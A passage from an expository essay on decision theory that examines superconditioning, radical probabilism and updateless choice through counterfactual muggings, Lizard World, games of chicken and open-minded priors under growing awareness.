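To choose among the columns, the observer needs to know what else she might have come to believe, and she can't work that out from the change she actually underwent. The smallest value, B = 1.6, has some appeal because it makes her experience as unsurprising as possible. But it also implies that she would have become certain that the cloth was not red if E had failed, and a glance in dim light could hardly have done that. B = 2 is symmetrical, since she would have ended up at either 80% or 20%, but she may not have thought of her glance that way.

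### Bringing in the changes that didn't happen

Huttegger extends the theorem in a way that takes account of those alternatives. Instead of a single q, he considers a whole set of credences q₁, q₂ and so on that the agent might end up with. A single larger space can represent all the possible changes, using evidence events E₁, E₂ and so on of which exactly one happens, if and only if there are weights bᵢ that sum to 1 and satisfy

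p(w) = Σ bᵢ · qᵢ(w) for every world w.

This is a general form of the reflection condition, and the weight bᵢ is the probability of Eᵢ in the larger space.

The extended theorem's condition is much harder to satisfy. The person who was 50% confident that a jellybean was red was sure to end up at 80% or 90% after looking. Diaconis and Zabell's condition holds for either change alone, but no weighted average of 0.8 and 0.9 equals 0.5, so no single larger prior covers both. If the man who took the drug now has a credence of 0.001 that he can fly and will soon have one of 0.99, the original theorem lets us represent the change as a response to evidence that had at most a 1 in 990 chance of arriving. But he knows that the change is certain, and his only possible future credence differs from his present one, so the extended condition fails.

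Some general rules for updating also fail the test. One well-known rule is to adopt, among the credences that satisfy a new constraint, the ones with the smallest *relative entropy*, a measure of how far they are from the agent's old credences. The doctor in the earlier example thought her patient had a 40% chance of carrying a gene and that a drug had a 50% chance of working if he did. If she learns that the second figure should be 80%, the rule lowers her credence in the gene to about 35.5%, and it does the same if she learns that the figure should be 20%. Any figure other than 50% leaves her below 40%, so her original 40% can't be an average of the possible results.

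This is an instance of a result that Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 for constraints on conditional probabilities. *Updating Probabilities* (2003) shows similarly that when an agent learns new probabilities for two suitable propositions, the relative-entropy rule differs from conditionalization in a larger space for almost every pair of values. A person can usually explain one change of mind by inventing some evidence for it. A general method for changing one's mind is harder to explain this way, because the same prior has to account for every result the method might have produced.

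Huttegger's weights can also settle the choice of B. If the observer of the cloth knew that she would end up at either 80% or 20%, each must have had a probability of 0.5, so B must be 2. But if she might also have stayed at 50%, she could have given 80%, 50% and 20% probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and her average would have been 50% either way. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 when she reaches 80% and otherwise pays only $80. Paying is then worth −$10 with the first set of weights and $62 with the second. She therefore needs an opinion about how likely each possible future credence was, as well as a list of them.

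### An ideal agent with a larger space

David Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent always conditionalizes. He described such an agent as "a severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence". He saw no conflict with Jeffrey, because he took Jeffrey's advice to be meant for fallible people who can't follow "counsels of perfection". On Lewis's picture, the ideal agent has the larger space from the start, so it already has a credence P(E) and doesn't have to work it out afterwards.

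Huttegger thinks his theorem narrows the difference between the two kinds of agent. If an agent's changes of belief satisfy the general reflection condition, she has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditionalizing. This is a good defense of Jeffrey's agent against the charge of irrationality, but a weaker defense of the fixed prior, because she may have many ideal counterparts. Each column of the table describes one, and they disagree about whether to pay the predictor. She can't do what her ideal counterpart would do until something determines which one to follow.

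Lewis's ideal is also a poor model for changes of belief that come from thinking, since an agent that already knows every logical truth has no reason to make them. If someone tests a large number and becomes 99% confident that it is prime, one could still build a larger space that treats the test result as evidence, but some of its worlds would be mathematically impossible. A prior over that space would reflect the person's ignorance, so a defender could no longer recommend it as the prior of a perfect reasoner.

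Some philosophers appeal to an underlying prior without claiming that the person ever held it as her credences. On a view that Timothy Williamson introduced and Sarah Moss developed, a person's credences at any time should be the result of conditionalizing such a prior on the evidence she has at that time, whatever her earlier credences were. This handles forgetting well, since someone who loses evidence conditionalizes on less.

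Huttegger shows that an agent could be certain of a proposition on Monday and certain of its negation on Tuesday, and both beliefs could come from one prior that gave the proposition a credence strictly between 0 and 1. A common prior becomes a stricter requirement only when he considers everything she might have believed on each day. Suppose her credence in rain could have been 0.7 or 0.9 on Monday and 0.2 or 0.4 on Tuesday. No number is a weighted average of both pairs, so there is no common prior. A bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't would have looked good to her on Monday and bad on Tuesday, whatever happened in between. If Tuesday's credences could have been 0.2 or 0.8 instead, a prior of 0.75 would work. She need never have held that credence, so the existence of such a prior doesn't show that it has guided her choices.

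### Hidden evidence

A defender can also say that the missing evidence is real but the agent can't see it. Demski illustrates this with a roommate who is a perfect orthodox Bayesian. She is certain of her observations and conditionalizes on every one, but someone who lives with her notices only that her opinions keep shifting. She occasionally explains a shift, such as deciding against getting a cat because she saw a hairball in a neighbor's apartment, but nobody could follow all the details. Demski calls this model *Bayes with a side-channel*. To an observer, her beliefs look like a radical probabilist's, although she is updating a fixed prior.

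Skyrms proposed a similar model of a machine with two layers. An engineer can describe how the machine's credences shift but can't trace the shifts to any evidence, while at the level of machine code the machine is conditionalizing. Huttegger points out that, by his theorem, this is possible only if the engineer's description satisfies the general reflection condition.

The hidden-evidence reply works for agents that actually store a probability for every signal. If the engineer opened the machine and found these probabilities, E would be a real signal and B would no longer be arbitrary. The machine could use the stored probabilities to choose a policy, and the roommate could do the same with hers.

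Jeffrey claimed that people need not be like the roommate. On Demski's account, Jeffrey allows beliefs to shift just as hers seem to, without positing a side-channel to explain the shifts. Demski suggests thinking of a stimulus as a kind of pressure on belief, which can be less than total and can also come from inside the brain. Neuroscientists may one day find a level at which brains conditionalize. Even then, a person deciding whether to pay a predictor would need the probabilities themselves, and she couldn't get them just by learning that her neurons had a prior.

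In standard updateless decision theory, the agent starts with a prior and uses it to choose a policy. Superconditioning starts with a change of belief and constructs a prior that would have produced it. An agent who builds her prior only after the predictor has asked for money can choose any P(E) within the theorem's limit, and so can reach whichever decision she prefers. She couldn't do that with a prior she had already fixed.

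### Fitting future beliefs inside a present prior

The agent could avoid working backwards by starting with credences about its own future credences. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives this proposal to an imaginary critic. The critic argues that if the agent trusts its later beliefs, the reflection condition already requires it to use them when it learns what they are. The agent can treat them as one more observation and plan for them in advance, so it never has to replace its prior.

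Demski answers that the agent must fit its possible future beliefs inside its present ones to consider them all, which is difficult if the future beliefs are as large as the present ones or larger. Ten yes-or-no questions can be answered in 1,024 ways. An agent that tracks only its credence in each answer, to the nearest 10%, could end up with any of 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations of credences. A policy that responds to the agent's beliefs must specify an act for each combination, and the prior must assign each one a probability. Tomorrow's beliefs may also include opinions about what the agent will believe the day after, and today's prior would have to cover those as well.

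An agent can, without contradiction, have credences over states of the world that specify its own beliefs. Game theorists routinely use models in which each state specifies what every player believes, but the modeler lays out the structure of those beliefs beforehand. An agent that will acquire new concepts, or think with far more computing power next year, can't lay out its future beliefs that way.

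The critic replies that the only problem is limited computing power, since agents may have to revise their priors when planning for every possible belief takes too much computation. Demski accepts this as one way to put it, but worries that it leaves updateless choice as the ideal that limited agents are trying to approximate. The arbitrariness of B makes that conclusion less attractive than it would be if size were the only difficulty. An agent that never had opinions about its future beliefs isn't approximating one particular larger prior, because many are available and extra computing power alone wouldn't narrow the choice.

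### What a policy takes as input

A policy is easy to follow when its input comes from outside the agent, such as a camera image or a sentence spoken by Omega. But an agent that spends an hour thinking receives no such input. If its policy responds only to outside input, the policy must prescribe the same act before and after the hour, even if the agent has had a fluid update and now thinks its old view was foolish.

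The agent could use evidence propositions as inputs when it has them, but these may be too coarse. Yablo argues that two propositions can be true in exactly the same worlds and still call for different updates, because different things make them true. A policy that identifies evidence only by the set of worlds where it holds must treat the two alike. A defender could divide the worlds more finely until the two propositions were true in different worlds, but this would again enlarge the space.

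Another option is to use the agent's new credences as the input. Huttegger notes that a proposition such as "my new probability for A is 3/4" can stand in for an experience that the agent can't put into words. He stresses that such a proposition describes the effect of the experience, whereas the events in a superconditioning space are supposed to represent its cause, so he prefers superconditioning for asking whether there could have been any evidence behind a change. He also calls the larger space "a purely formal construct", since the theorem guarantees that suitable events exist without specifying what they are.

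When the agent is always certain of its own credences, its present credence that it will end up with q₁ equals b₁, the weight of the event E₁ that leads to q₁. When it isn't certain, the two can differ. Huttegger discusses a pair of possible future belief states, adapted from work by Kevin Dorst, in each of which the agent is 90% confident that it is in the other one. If E₁, the event that leads to the first state, has a weight of 0.25, the agent's present credence that it will end up in that state is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7.

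Suppose a predictor asks for $100 in the first state and pays $120 in the second if it predicts that the agent would pay when asked. The policy of paying then has an expected value of $65 under the weights of the events, but −$34 under the agent's credences about itself. Huttegger concludes that these future beliefs are defective and that a superconditioning space can exist even when no genuine learning has occurred. He therefore treats the existence of such a space as at most a necessary condition for rational learning.

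An agent also has to be able to carry out its policy. The observer of the cloth can't check whether E has happened, because E isn't among the propositions she understands. She can notice only that she has become 80% confident. If two events in the larger space would have left her with the same credences, she can't respond to them differently. So her policies can only be rules about what to do when she has certain credences, and the probability she needs is the one she assigned, before looking, to becoming 80% confident.

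If she had such a credence, it was already part of her ordinary prior, and she can use it to evaluate the predictor's offer without inventing a hidden event. If she had none, the theorem allows any probability up to 0.625, and she can justify either answer to the predictor by choosing a probability in that range.

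## The argument against choosing policies by an early prior

An agent that constructs a larger prior after the fact can justify almost any policy, so a defender of updateless choice needs a reason to stay with the prior the agent really had. A radical probabilist can argue that the agent soon runs out of such reasons:

1. An updateless agent ranks policies by one early set of credences, its prior.
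2. Its reason for using the prior is that the prior is its best view of how the world might be.
3. Later credences from a process the agent trusts may be better, and the agent need not be able to derive them from its earlier ones.
4. So once they arrive, the prior is no longer its best view, even of branches that did not happen.

If all four premises are true, the agent loses its reason for ranking policies by the prior. Most of the material for this argument comes from Demski, who wants to loosen updateless choice rather than abandon it.

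The first premise is nearly a definition, but it doesn't specify which prior to use. An agent has had many earlier sets of credences, and any of them could serve. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people who discuss decision problems usually make this choice without mentioning it. In Nesov's story, Omega tells the agent that the coin has landed tails. If the agent took the story at face value, it would start with no credence in heads and refuse to pay. To get the familiar answer that it should pay, one has to use its credences from a time when it thought heads and tails equally likely, although the story doesn't specify that choice.

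### The same coin every week

Demski's first case begins like the ordinary mugging, and the agent pays $100. Omega then returns every week, forever, with the same request about the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

Suppose a dollar next week is worth 99 cents to the agent today. (Demski assumes some discount of this kind so that the totals are finite.) Paying forever is then worth 4,950/(1 − 0.99) = $495,000 by the agent's prior. Paying for n weeks and then stopping is worth 495,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is always less. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000, but its calculation for the following weeks is the same as it was at the start, so it never stops paying.

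Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then for giving up so much money for the sake of a heads world that never existed, but that feeling is poor evidence for the fourth premise. The agent learned in the first week how the coin fell and has learned nothing relevant since, so its opinion about the coin is no better than when it first agreed to pay. One commenter compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition.

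In a second version, Omega uses a digit of the binary expansion of π instead of a coin. Before the agent computes the digit, it gives each value a credence of 0.5, so by its prior the offer is just as good. Unlike a coin flip's result, though, the digit could not have been different, so an agent that computes it learns that the branch it has been paying to help was impossible. This is closer to what the fourth premise describes, because thinking longer has improved the agent's view of the branch that did not happen.

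A defender can reply that if an agent expected such offers and really couldn't yet compute the digit, it would have wanted to commit itself to paying. On this view, the agent should believe the result of its calculation but still choose the policy that looked best before it calculated, as it does with the coin. Anyone who rejects this needs a reason why learning by calculation should change the agent's choices when learning by observation doesn't.

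### Lizard World

Agents don't start out with the probabilities of a decision problem. As Demski describes it, a realistic agent has lived for a while, learned about the world and become confident that it now faces Omega. For the agent to pay when Omega asks, its prior must also contain nothing else that bears on its response.

Suppose the agent's prior gave a 50% chance that it would find itself on Earth and a 50% chance that it would find itself in Lizard World, a world ruled by lizards. The lizards admire agents who act on their latest beliefs, and they give $20,000 to any visitor whose policy would have been to refuse muggings on Earth. By the prior, a policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000. The agent therefore refuses, even though it has lived on Earth all its life and is certain that it isn't in Lizard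 World.

If the lizards pay $10 million, they can have a prior probability of 1 in 2,000 instead of 50% and still outweigh Omega, since their expected payment is $5,000 and paying Omega is worth slightly less than $4,950. Other imaginary creatures might reward the agent for anything else it could do on Earth.

A narrow prior could leave such creatures out, but an agent needs a broad one to learn, because no amount of ordinary evidence will raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. Demski's example is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. An updateless agent with a prior like this could spend its life obeying creatures it knows it will never meet.

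One commenter doubted that the problem would be so common, because for every world that rewards some behavior, the prior may contain another that punishes it, and the two could cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the case, but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He expected that an agent whose designers hadn't addressed the problem would often be influenced more by other branches than by what it knew about its own.

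Another commenter objected that odd priors can harm any Bayesian. Someone who conditionalizes may start out fairly confident that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and she will then avoid apples all her life. The commenter asked why one would single out the updateless agent when a reasonable prior would protect both.

Demski answered that the updateless agent has both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the second is harder to deal with. A person who conditionalizes can be misled only by a hypothesis that fits everything she has observed. The god who hides until after death fits her observations, but Lizard World doesn't once she knows she is on Earth. The updateless agent doesn't conditionalize, so it keeps giving weight to hypotheses that its observations have refuted. A good prior would protect both agents, but the updateless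 one needs a much better prior and can't use experience to correct a bad one.

The imaginary critic in Demski's essay isn't troubled by Lizard World. The critic says that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own situation only for a good reason, and that a 50% chance of a large reward is one. Demski replies that this chance is a reason only according to the prior. It is a good reason only if the prior is a good guide, which people simply assume when they describe decision problems.

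### Caring about worlds instead of believing in them

According to the critic, an agent must trust its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. This is a version of the second premise. Other defenders of updateless choice can reject that premise by treating the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, rather than as a description of reality.

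The mathematics permits this because, in the sum that defines a policy's value, the probability of each world appears only as a multiplier of the utility there. The ranking of policies therefore depends only on the product of the two. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 and cares equally about both branches ranks policies the same way as one that gives heads a probability of 0.1 and cares nine times as much about what happens on heads.

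Wei Dai's first version of the theory was already about an algorithm's preferences over how programs run, and he comes close to this reading in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He says that the theory turns different approaches to anthropic reasoning into different preferences. (Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists and is a particular observer.) He asks whether this is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from, rather than treating it as a solution.

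If the prior measures how much the agent cares about each possibility, evidence can't refute it. An agent can know that the coin fell tails and still care about what would have happened on heads, just as a person can care about strangers she will never meet. The second premise is then false, so the argument fails, and the agent that pays Omega every week isn't mistaken about anything.

This defense weakens the argument for paying, because the $4,950 is no longer a reason for anyone who doesn't share the agent's concerns. Someone who cares only about the actual branch can refuse Omega, and the theory gives her no reason to change her mind. It is also hard to believe that the 0.5 in Nesov's story is purely a matter of taste. The agent gave heads half the weight because it thought the coin was fair. If it came to think that the coin had only a 0.5% chance of landing heads, it would presumably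 want to give that branch much less weight, too little to justify paying. Concern that depends this closely on the odds has to change when the agent's estimate of the odds improves.

An agent may also change what it cares about for other reasons. Demski writes in *Reflective Bayesianism* that no law of Bayesian reasoning makes an agent's own utility function the best one. He mentions a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people, because by his present values the result would be terrible. Agents resist arbitrary changes in their values for the same reason, but a person can still hope that reflection will improve her values.

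If a trusted process can improve an agent's concerns, one can restate the third and fourth premises in terms of care, but the restated argument is weaker. An agent that trusts its future beliefs expects to do better by acting on them. But if it expects its concerns to change, it expects its future self to pursue something else, which is usually worse by its present concerns. It has a reason to welcome the change only if it already cares about having the right concerns.

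Even then, an updateless agent may be unable to act on what it learns. Demski gave a commenter the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it values puppies or rainbows, thinks each equally likely, and will later find out. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if the agent values rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if the agent values puppies. The table gives each policy's expected value under the prior, first if each possible set of values applies only to the world in which the agent has those values, and then if each set applies equally to both worlds.

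| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever it learns that it values | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever it learns that it doesn't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the agent sensibly makes whichever it learns it values. In the second, it makes rainbows regardless of what it learns, because rainbows are easier to produce and a rainbow-lover would want them in the puppy-lover's world too. The defense recommends this concern for other worlds, but here it stops the agent from acting on what it learns about its own values.

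### Expecting one's own prior to do best

The third premise is that later credences may be better. The critic in Demski's dialogue replies that an agent cannot judge any credences to be better than the ones it has. The critic cites a result about the practical value of beliefs. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain who doesn't yet know what she will use it for. She may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. She can rate any credence, her own or someone else's, by averaging over the good and bad decisions it might lead to.

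Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If she acts on a credence of x, she will buy whenever the price is below 100x. By her actual credence p, this is worth

100 · (px − x²/2) dollars,

which is largest when x = p. At p = 0.3, acting on her own credence is worth $4.50. Acting on a credence of 0.5 is worth only $2.50, because she would sometimes pay up to $50 for a ticket she thinks is worth $30.

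Using a 1989 theorem by M. J. Schervish, Levinstein shows that the same thing happens for a wide range of expected decisions. Under some natural assumptions, an agent who rates credences by their usefulness is using a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that any coherent agent who uses it expects her own credence to do better than any other number. Not every measure of accuracy has this property. Someone 60% confident of rain who measured error by the distance between her credence and the truth (1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't) would expect a credence of 1 to do better than her own.

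Demski accepts the result but says it covers only rival beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, as long as she doesn't know exactly what they are. In the ticket example, suppose Alice trusts a forecaster who will end up at either 0.9 or 0.1. Since her own credence is 0.3, she must give a 25% chance to his ending up at 0.9. Acting on his credence will be worth $40.50 if he ends up at 0.9 and $0.50 if he ends up at 0.1. On average, it is worth 0.25 × 40.50 + 0.75 × 0.50 = $10.50, which is more than twice what she expects from acting on her own. So she should prefer the forecaster's credence to hers, even though she prefers hers to every other specific number.

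An agent can think the same of its own later credences, so Levinstein's result doesn't refute the third premise. The critic proposed earlier that the agent treat the better credences as one more observation. This works in the ticket example, where Alice can list both possible forecasts, but it may not work when the better set of beliefs is as large as her own.

*Reflective Bayesianism* looks at what an agent would have to believe to endorse its own Bayesian reasoning. One such belief is "my prior is best", meaning that no other set of credences could contain more information about the world unless it drew on observations. Demski calls this multiverse frequentism, because it treats a prior as if it recorded how often each kind of universe really occurs. He thinks this view has influenced how people talk about priors, though he doesn't accuse anyone of consciously holding it.

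The belief that only observation can improve an agent's credences is most clearly wrong when she could learn by computing. Someone who doesn't know the prime factors of a large number can still describe the credences she would have after running an accurate factoring program, and she can rationally prefer them to her own before running it. To hold that only observation could help, she would have to assume that she already had unlimited computing power.

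Demski also examines an argument that an updateless agent would never want to change its rule. The agent can sample possible worlds from its prior and see how each policy does on average. It picks the best policy by definition, so no other rule could look better to it. Demski finds three mistakes in this:

- The argument confuses what the agent will do with what it expects itself to do. An agent that can't yet work out its future choice might prefer to commit now to a fairly good act, because it would then at least know what it was going to do.
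- The average over sampled worlds may differ from the value the agent currently assigns to a policy. Suppose a policy pays off only if a certain large number is prime. An exhaustive calculation would give the policy its full value or none, while an agent that hasn't done the calculation may value it somewhere in between.
- The argument assumes that other policies have no extra information. But an agent could prefer to turn itself into one that thinks for longer and ends up with an entirely different policy.

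These mistakes are also possible under the caring interpretation. Even if the weights on worlds are a matter of taste, the agent still has to estimate what each policy would cause in each world. Its estimates can be wrong, and more thinking can correct them. A defender who treats the weights as beyond criticism has no similar reason to keep the agent's first estimates.

### A prior that already plans to defer

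Even if the third premise is true, an agent that expects its later credences to be better can use its prior to choose a policy of acting on them. So the premise doesn't show that the prior is a bad basis for choosing policies.

Take the agent whose prior gives a 10% chance that it will meet No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega. Suppose it will think the matter over before it meets anyone. It trusts its thinking and expects its credence in No-mega to end up at 50% with probability 0.2 or at zero with probability 0.8. If it plans to pay Omega whatever it concludes, its policy is worth $4,455, as before. If it plans to refuse at 50% and pay at zero, its policy is worth 0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 4,950 = $4,960. Using the later credences is therefore the better policy even when judged by the prior. If the agent later reaches 50% and refuses, it is still following the policy it chose by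 its prior, so it never has to decide which set of credences to use.

The fourth premise therefore doesn't lead to the conclusion when the agent foresees and trusts the revision. The prior may no longer be the agent's best view, but the policy the agent chose using it already accounts for the better view.

According to the fourth premise, later credences are also better about branches that did not happen, but this conflates two kinds of revision. The first is ordinary updating. After the agent sees tails, its credence in heads is zero, and if it ranked policies by that credence, it would refuse Omega and lose what updateless choice was meant to secure. The second is forming a better opinion of how much weight the heads branch deserved before the toss, which the argument needs if it is to be about more than ordinary updating. The agent might form this opinion by discovering that the coin was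 badly weighted, or by realizing that its old reasons for expecting No-mega were confused.

Radical probabilism doesn't distinguish these revisions, since both are changes of credence. Someone who accepts the argument but still wants to pay Omega has to separate for herself the later thoughts that correct her view of the branches from those that only reveal which branch she is in. Someone who is happy to refuse Omega doesn't need the distinction, but the argument adds little to her case for acting on her latest beliefs.

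The remaining case is a revision that nobody foresaw. An agent that had never imagined No-mega could not have planned for coming to believe in it. A defender of updateless choice might suggest a blanket policy, such as "whatever credences careful thinking leads you to, choose your policy by those". The agent could adopt this without listing the possible results, just as the person with the large number could trust the factoring program. But this agent uses its original prior only once, to decide which process to trust, and then ranks policies by its newer credences. Its choice is still formally updateless, but the defender has accepted most of what the radical probabilist wanted.

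The argument is strongest in these unforeseen cases, where it gives the agent a reason to stop relying on a prior that it now thinks was mistaken and that didn't allow for the mistake. But it doesn't show that the agent should rank policies by its current credences instead, since those give no weight to the branches it has ruled out.

### The cost of committing early

Martín Soto reaches a less sweeping conclusion in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), an essay about whether highly intelligent AI systems would avoid conflict by being updateless. He accepts that someone who has a prior and simply wants to maximize expected value according to it should be updateless. But he objects that an agent has to fix its prior at some point, and whenever it does, there will be an unlimited amount it doesn't know.

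Soto describes a trade-off. An agent that learns the trillionth digit of π and lets its actions depend on it can use the digit wherever it proves useful. But it will no longer cooperate with the version of itself that might have found a different digit, so it will lose counterfactual muggings based on that digit. Agents rarely know exactly where the digit would be useful, but one that did could have both benefits. For example, if its only use for the digit were to answer a question on a quiz show, it could commit to computing the digit for the show and then forgetting it.

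Soto argues that an agent that learned everything first and decided afterwards what to use would lose the advantage of not updating, because its decision would depend on everything it had learned.

His main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose winning is worth 10, swerving is worth 0 and a crash is worth −100. If a driver thinks there is a 95% chance that her opponent will swerve, committing to going straight is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 by her prior. She may also worry that if she thinks about him for longer, she will discover that he has already committed and will then have to swerve, so she commits now. If he has the same prior and reasons in the same way, both follow the best policy by that prior and crash, though a little more thought might have corrected the prior.

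Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. He wrote that such an agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so what it learns can't damage its coordination with other versions of itself. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn in this sense, but he objected that the agent uses its prior to decide, once and for all, which information will affect its actions, and that it can decide badly. In another reply, he granted that it would help if the prior already included such worries, but argued that the prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

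Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, although he supports this with examples rather than a theorem. A defender of updatelessness could accept his chicken example and blame the drivers' overconfidence for the result. But in Soto's account, the updateless choice makes that overconfidence permanent, since a driver who acted on her latest beliefs would swerve as soon as she saw that the other driver wasn't going to.

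Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on its own calculations but not on its observations. It would pay when Omega tossed a coin and refuse once it had computed the digit of π. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so each driver could work out what the other was likely to do before committing. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also recommended relying on a prior about physics and learning freely about logic. Such a rule would supply the reason, missing in the π case, for treating calculation and observation differently.

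Soto objected that other agents might not follow the rule and might gain by committing before thinking. He also denied that there is a sharp line between what an agent learns by calculation and what it learns by observation. In support, he cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no belief is purely one or the other, and he noted a connection with radical probabilism.

The commenter didn't see the problem. Given a prior over universes and an observation channel, one can define an agent that keeps its prior when observations arrive through the channel and updates on whatever it computes internally. That rule is clear enough for a machine with a camera, but less clear for an agent of the kind Jeffrey described, whose opinions shift under influences it can't trace to any particular input. Even for the machine, the rule treats cases that look alike differently. An agent that computes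 the digit of π will refuse to pay Omega, while one that reads the same digit in a printed table has made an observation, so it will keep paying until it does the calculation itself.

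## Updateless choice with a prior that can be revised

An updateless agent could learn by revising its prior when it calculates but not when it observes. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed a different rule in a 2023 LessWrong post. Their agent revises its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed, but not when it observes something it had already considered possible.

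In a board game, for example, a player's prior can cover her uncertainty about what her opponent will do. But she may also have no idea that a certain rule exists. If she discovers the rule halfway through, her *awareness* has grown, and the prior she used to choose her strategy left out something important.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores such discoveries and keeps to its policy. This is dynamically consistent but not always possible. If the new rule forbids the move the player had planned, her policy doesn't specify what to do instead.

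An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior it should have had when it first became updateless, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It answers by its present standards and adopts that prior. It then follows the policy that is best under the new prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A LessWrong commenter noticed that this resembles Meacham's proposal that an agent should estimate its initial credences and carry out the plan they favor, though Meacham's paper doesn't discuss growing awareness.

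### A third way the game could have gone

Suppose the agent has just learned that Omega's coin fell tails when it thinks of something new. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega might have fined $30,000 anyone it predicted would pay on tails. The agent decides that it should have given this a 20% chance. It has no reason to change its view of the coin, so it divides the other 80% equally between heads and tails. (The figures are only for illustration.)

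| Credences used | Heads | Tails | Fine | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | +$4,950 |
| Revised prior | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −$2,040 |
| Original prior conditioned on tails | 0 | 1 | not considered | −$100 |

By the revised prior, paying is worth 4,000 − 40 − 6,000 = −$2,040, so the agent refuses. An agent that conditionalized on tails would also refuse, but it would do so however small the fine was, because it gives heads no weight. The open-minded agent still counts the $10,000 it would have received on heads. If the fine were only $10,000, paying would be worth 4,000 − 40 − 2,000 = $1,960, and it would pay.

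Conditionalization could not have produced the revision. Before the agent thought of the fine, it was certain that the coin would land heads or tails, and conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1.

### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues use a game of chicken as their main example. Alice is driving towards a predictor that moves first but knows how she will respond. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does. Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she adopts the policy of always going straight and expects to get 0.

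But the predictor goes straight. Alice had thought this impossible given her policy, and she now realizes that some predictors might be "crazy", meaning they go straight whatever she does. (Such a predictor need not be irrational. It might have unusual preferences, or be committed to some principle of fairness she hasn't thought of.) She has to decide how likely she should have considered crazy predictors at the start.

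| Alice's response after thinking of crazy predictors | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Value if 50% are crazy | Value if 5% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should swerve if her revised prior for a crazy predictor is above 1/10. If her principle were to give each type equal probability, that prior would be 50% and she would swerve. Macé and colleagues consider that principle unrealistic and suggest that she might instead think about the evolutionary processes that could have produced the drivers she meets.

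If Alice's revised prior gives a crazy predictor a probability of only 5%, she keeps going straight. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so she can work out that this one must be crazy and knows that she is about to crash. An agent that acted on its latest beliefs would swerve. Alice goes straight because that policy wins against normal predictors, which she thinks she was much more likely to meet. So revising her prior to include a new possibility hasn't made her update on what she sees.

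### Keeping the old ratios

In the mugging with a fine, the agent kept heads and tails equally likely when it made room for the new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule of this kind, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent's awareness grows, the ratio of its credences in any two incompatible propositions it was already aware of should stay the same. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

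That credence can decide the policy. In the mugging with a $30,000 fine, paying is the better policy if the agent's credence in the fine is below about 14%. Two agents that began with the same prior, thought of the same possibility and kept the same ratios could still disagree about whether to pay.

Critics of the rule, including Anna Mahtani and the coauthors Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argue that thinking of a new possibility can be relevant to the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the agent realizes that Omega might have used a trick coin that always lands tails, and thinks it should have given this a 20% chance. The probability of heads should then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and that of tails 0.6, so their ratio has to change. With the usual prize of $10,000, the agent should pay at either ratio. But if the prize on heads were $120, the expected value of paying would be $10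 at the old ratio and $48 − $60 = −$12 at the new one.

The 20% must also be the probability that was right before the toss. Once the agent has seen tails, conditionalization raises the probability of a trick coin to 0.2/0.6, or one in three. If the agent put that higher figure into its revised prior, it would be partly updating on tails, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid. Alice risks the same mistake because she thought of crazy predictors only after one had apparently driven at her.

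In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew examines whether the usual arguments for conditionalization can settle how to respond to growing awareness. Arguments that agree about new evidence support different rules for growing awareness, some too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains responses to growing awareness much less than responses to evidence. This suits a radical probabilist, but it means that an open-minded agent can't calculate its revised prior from the old one.

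### Learning after a delay

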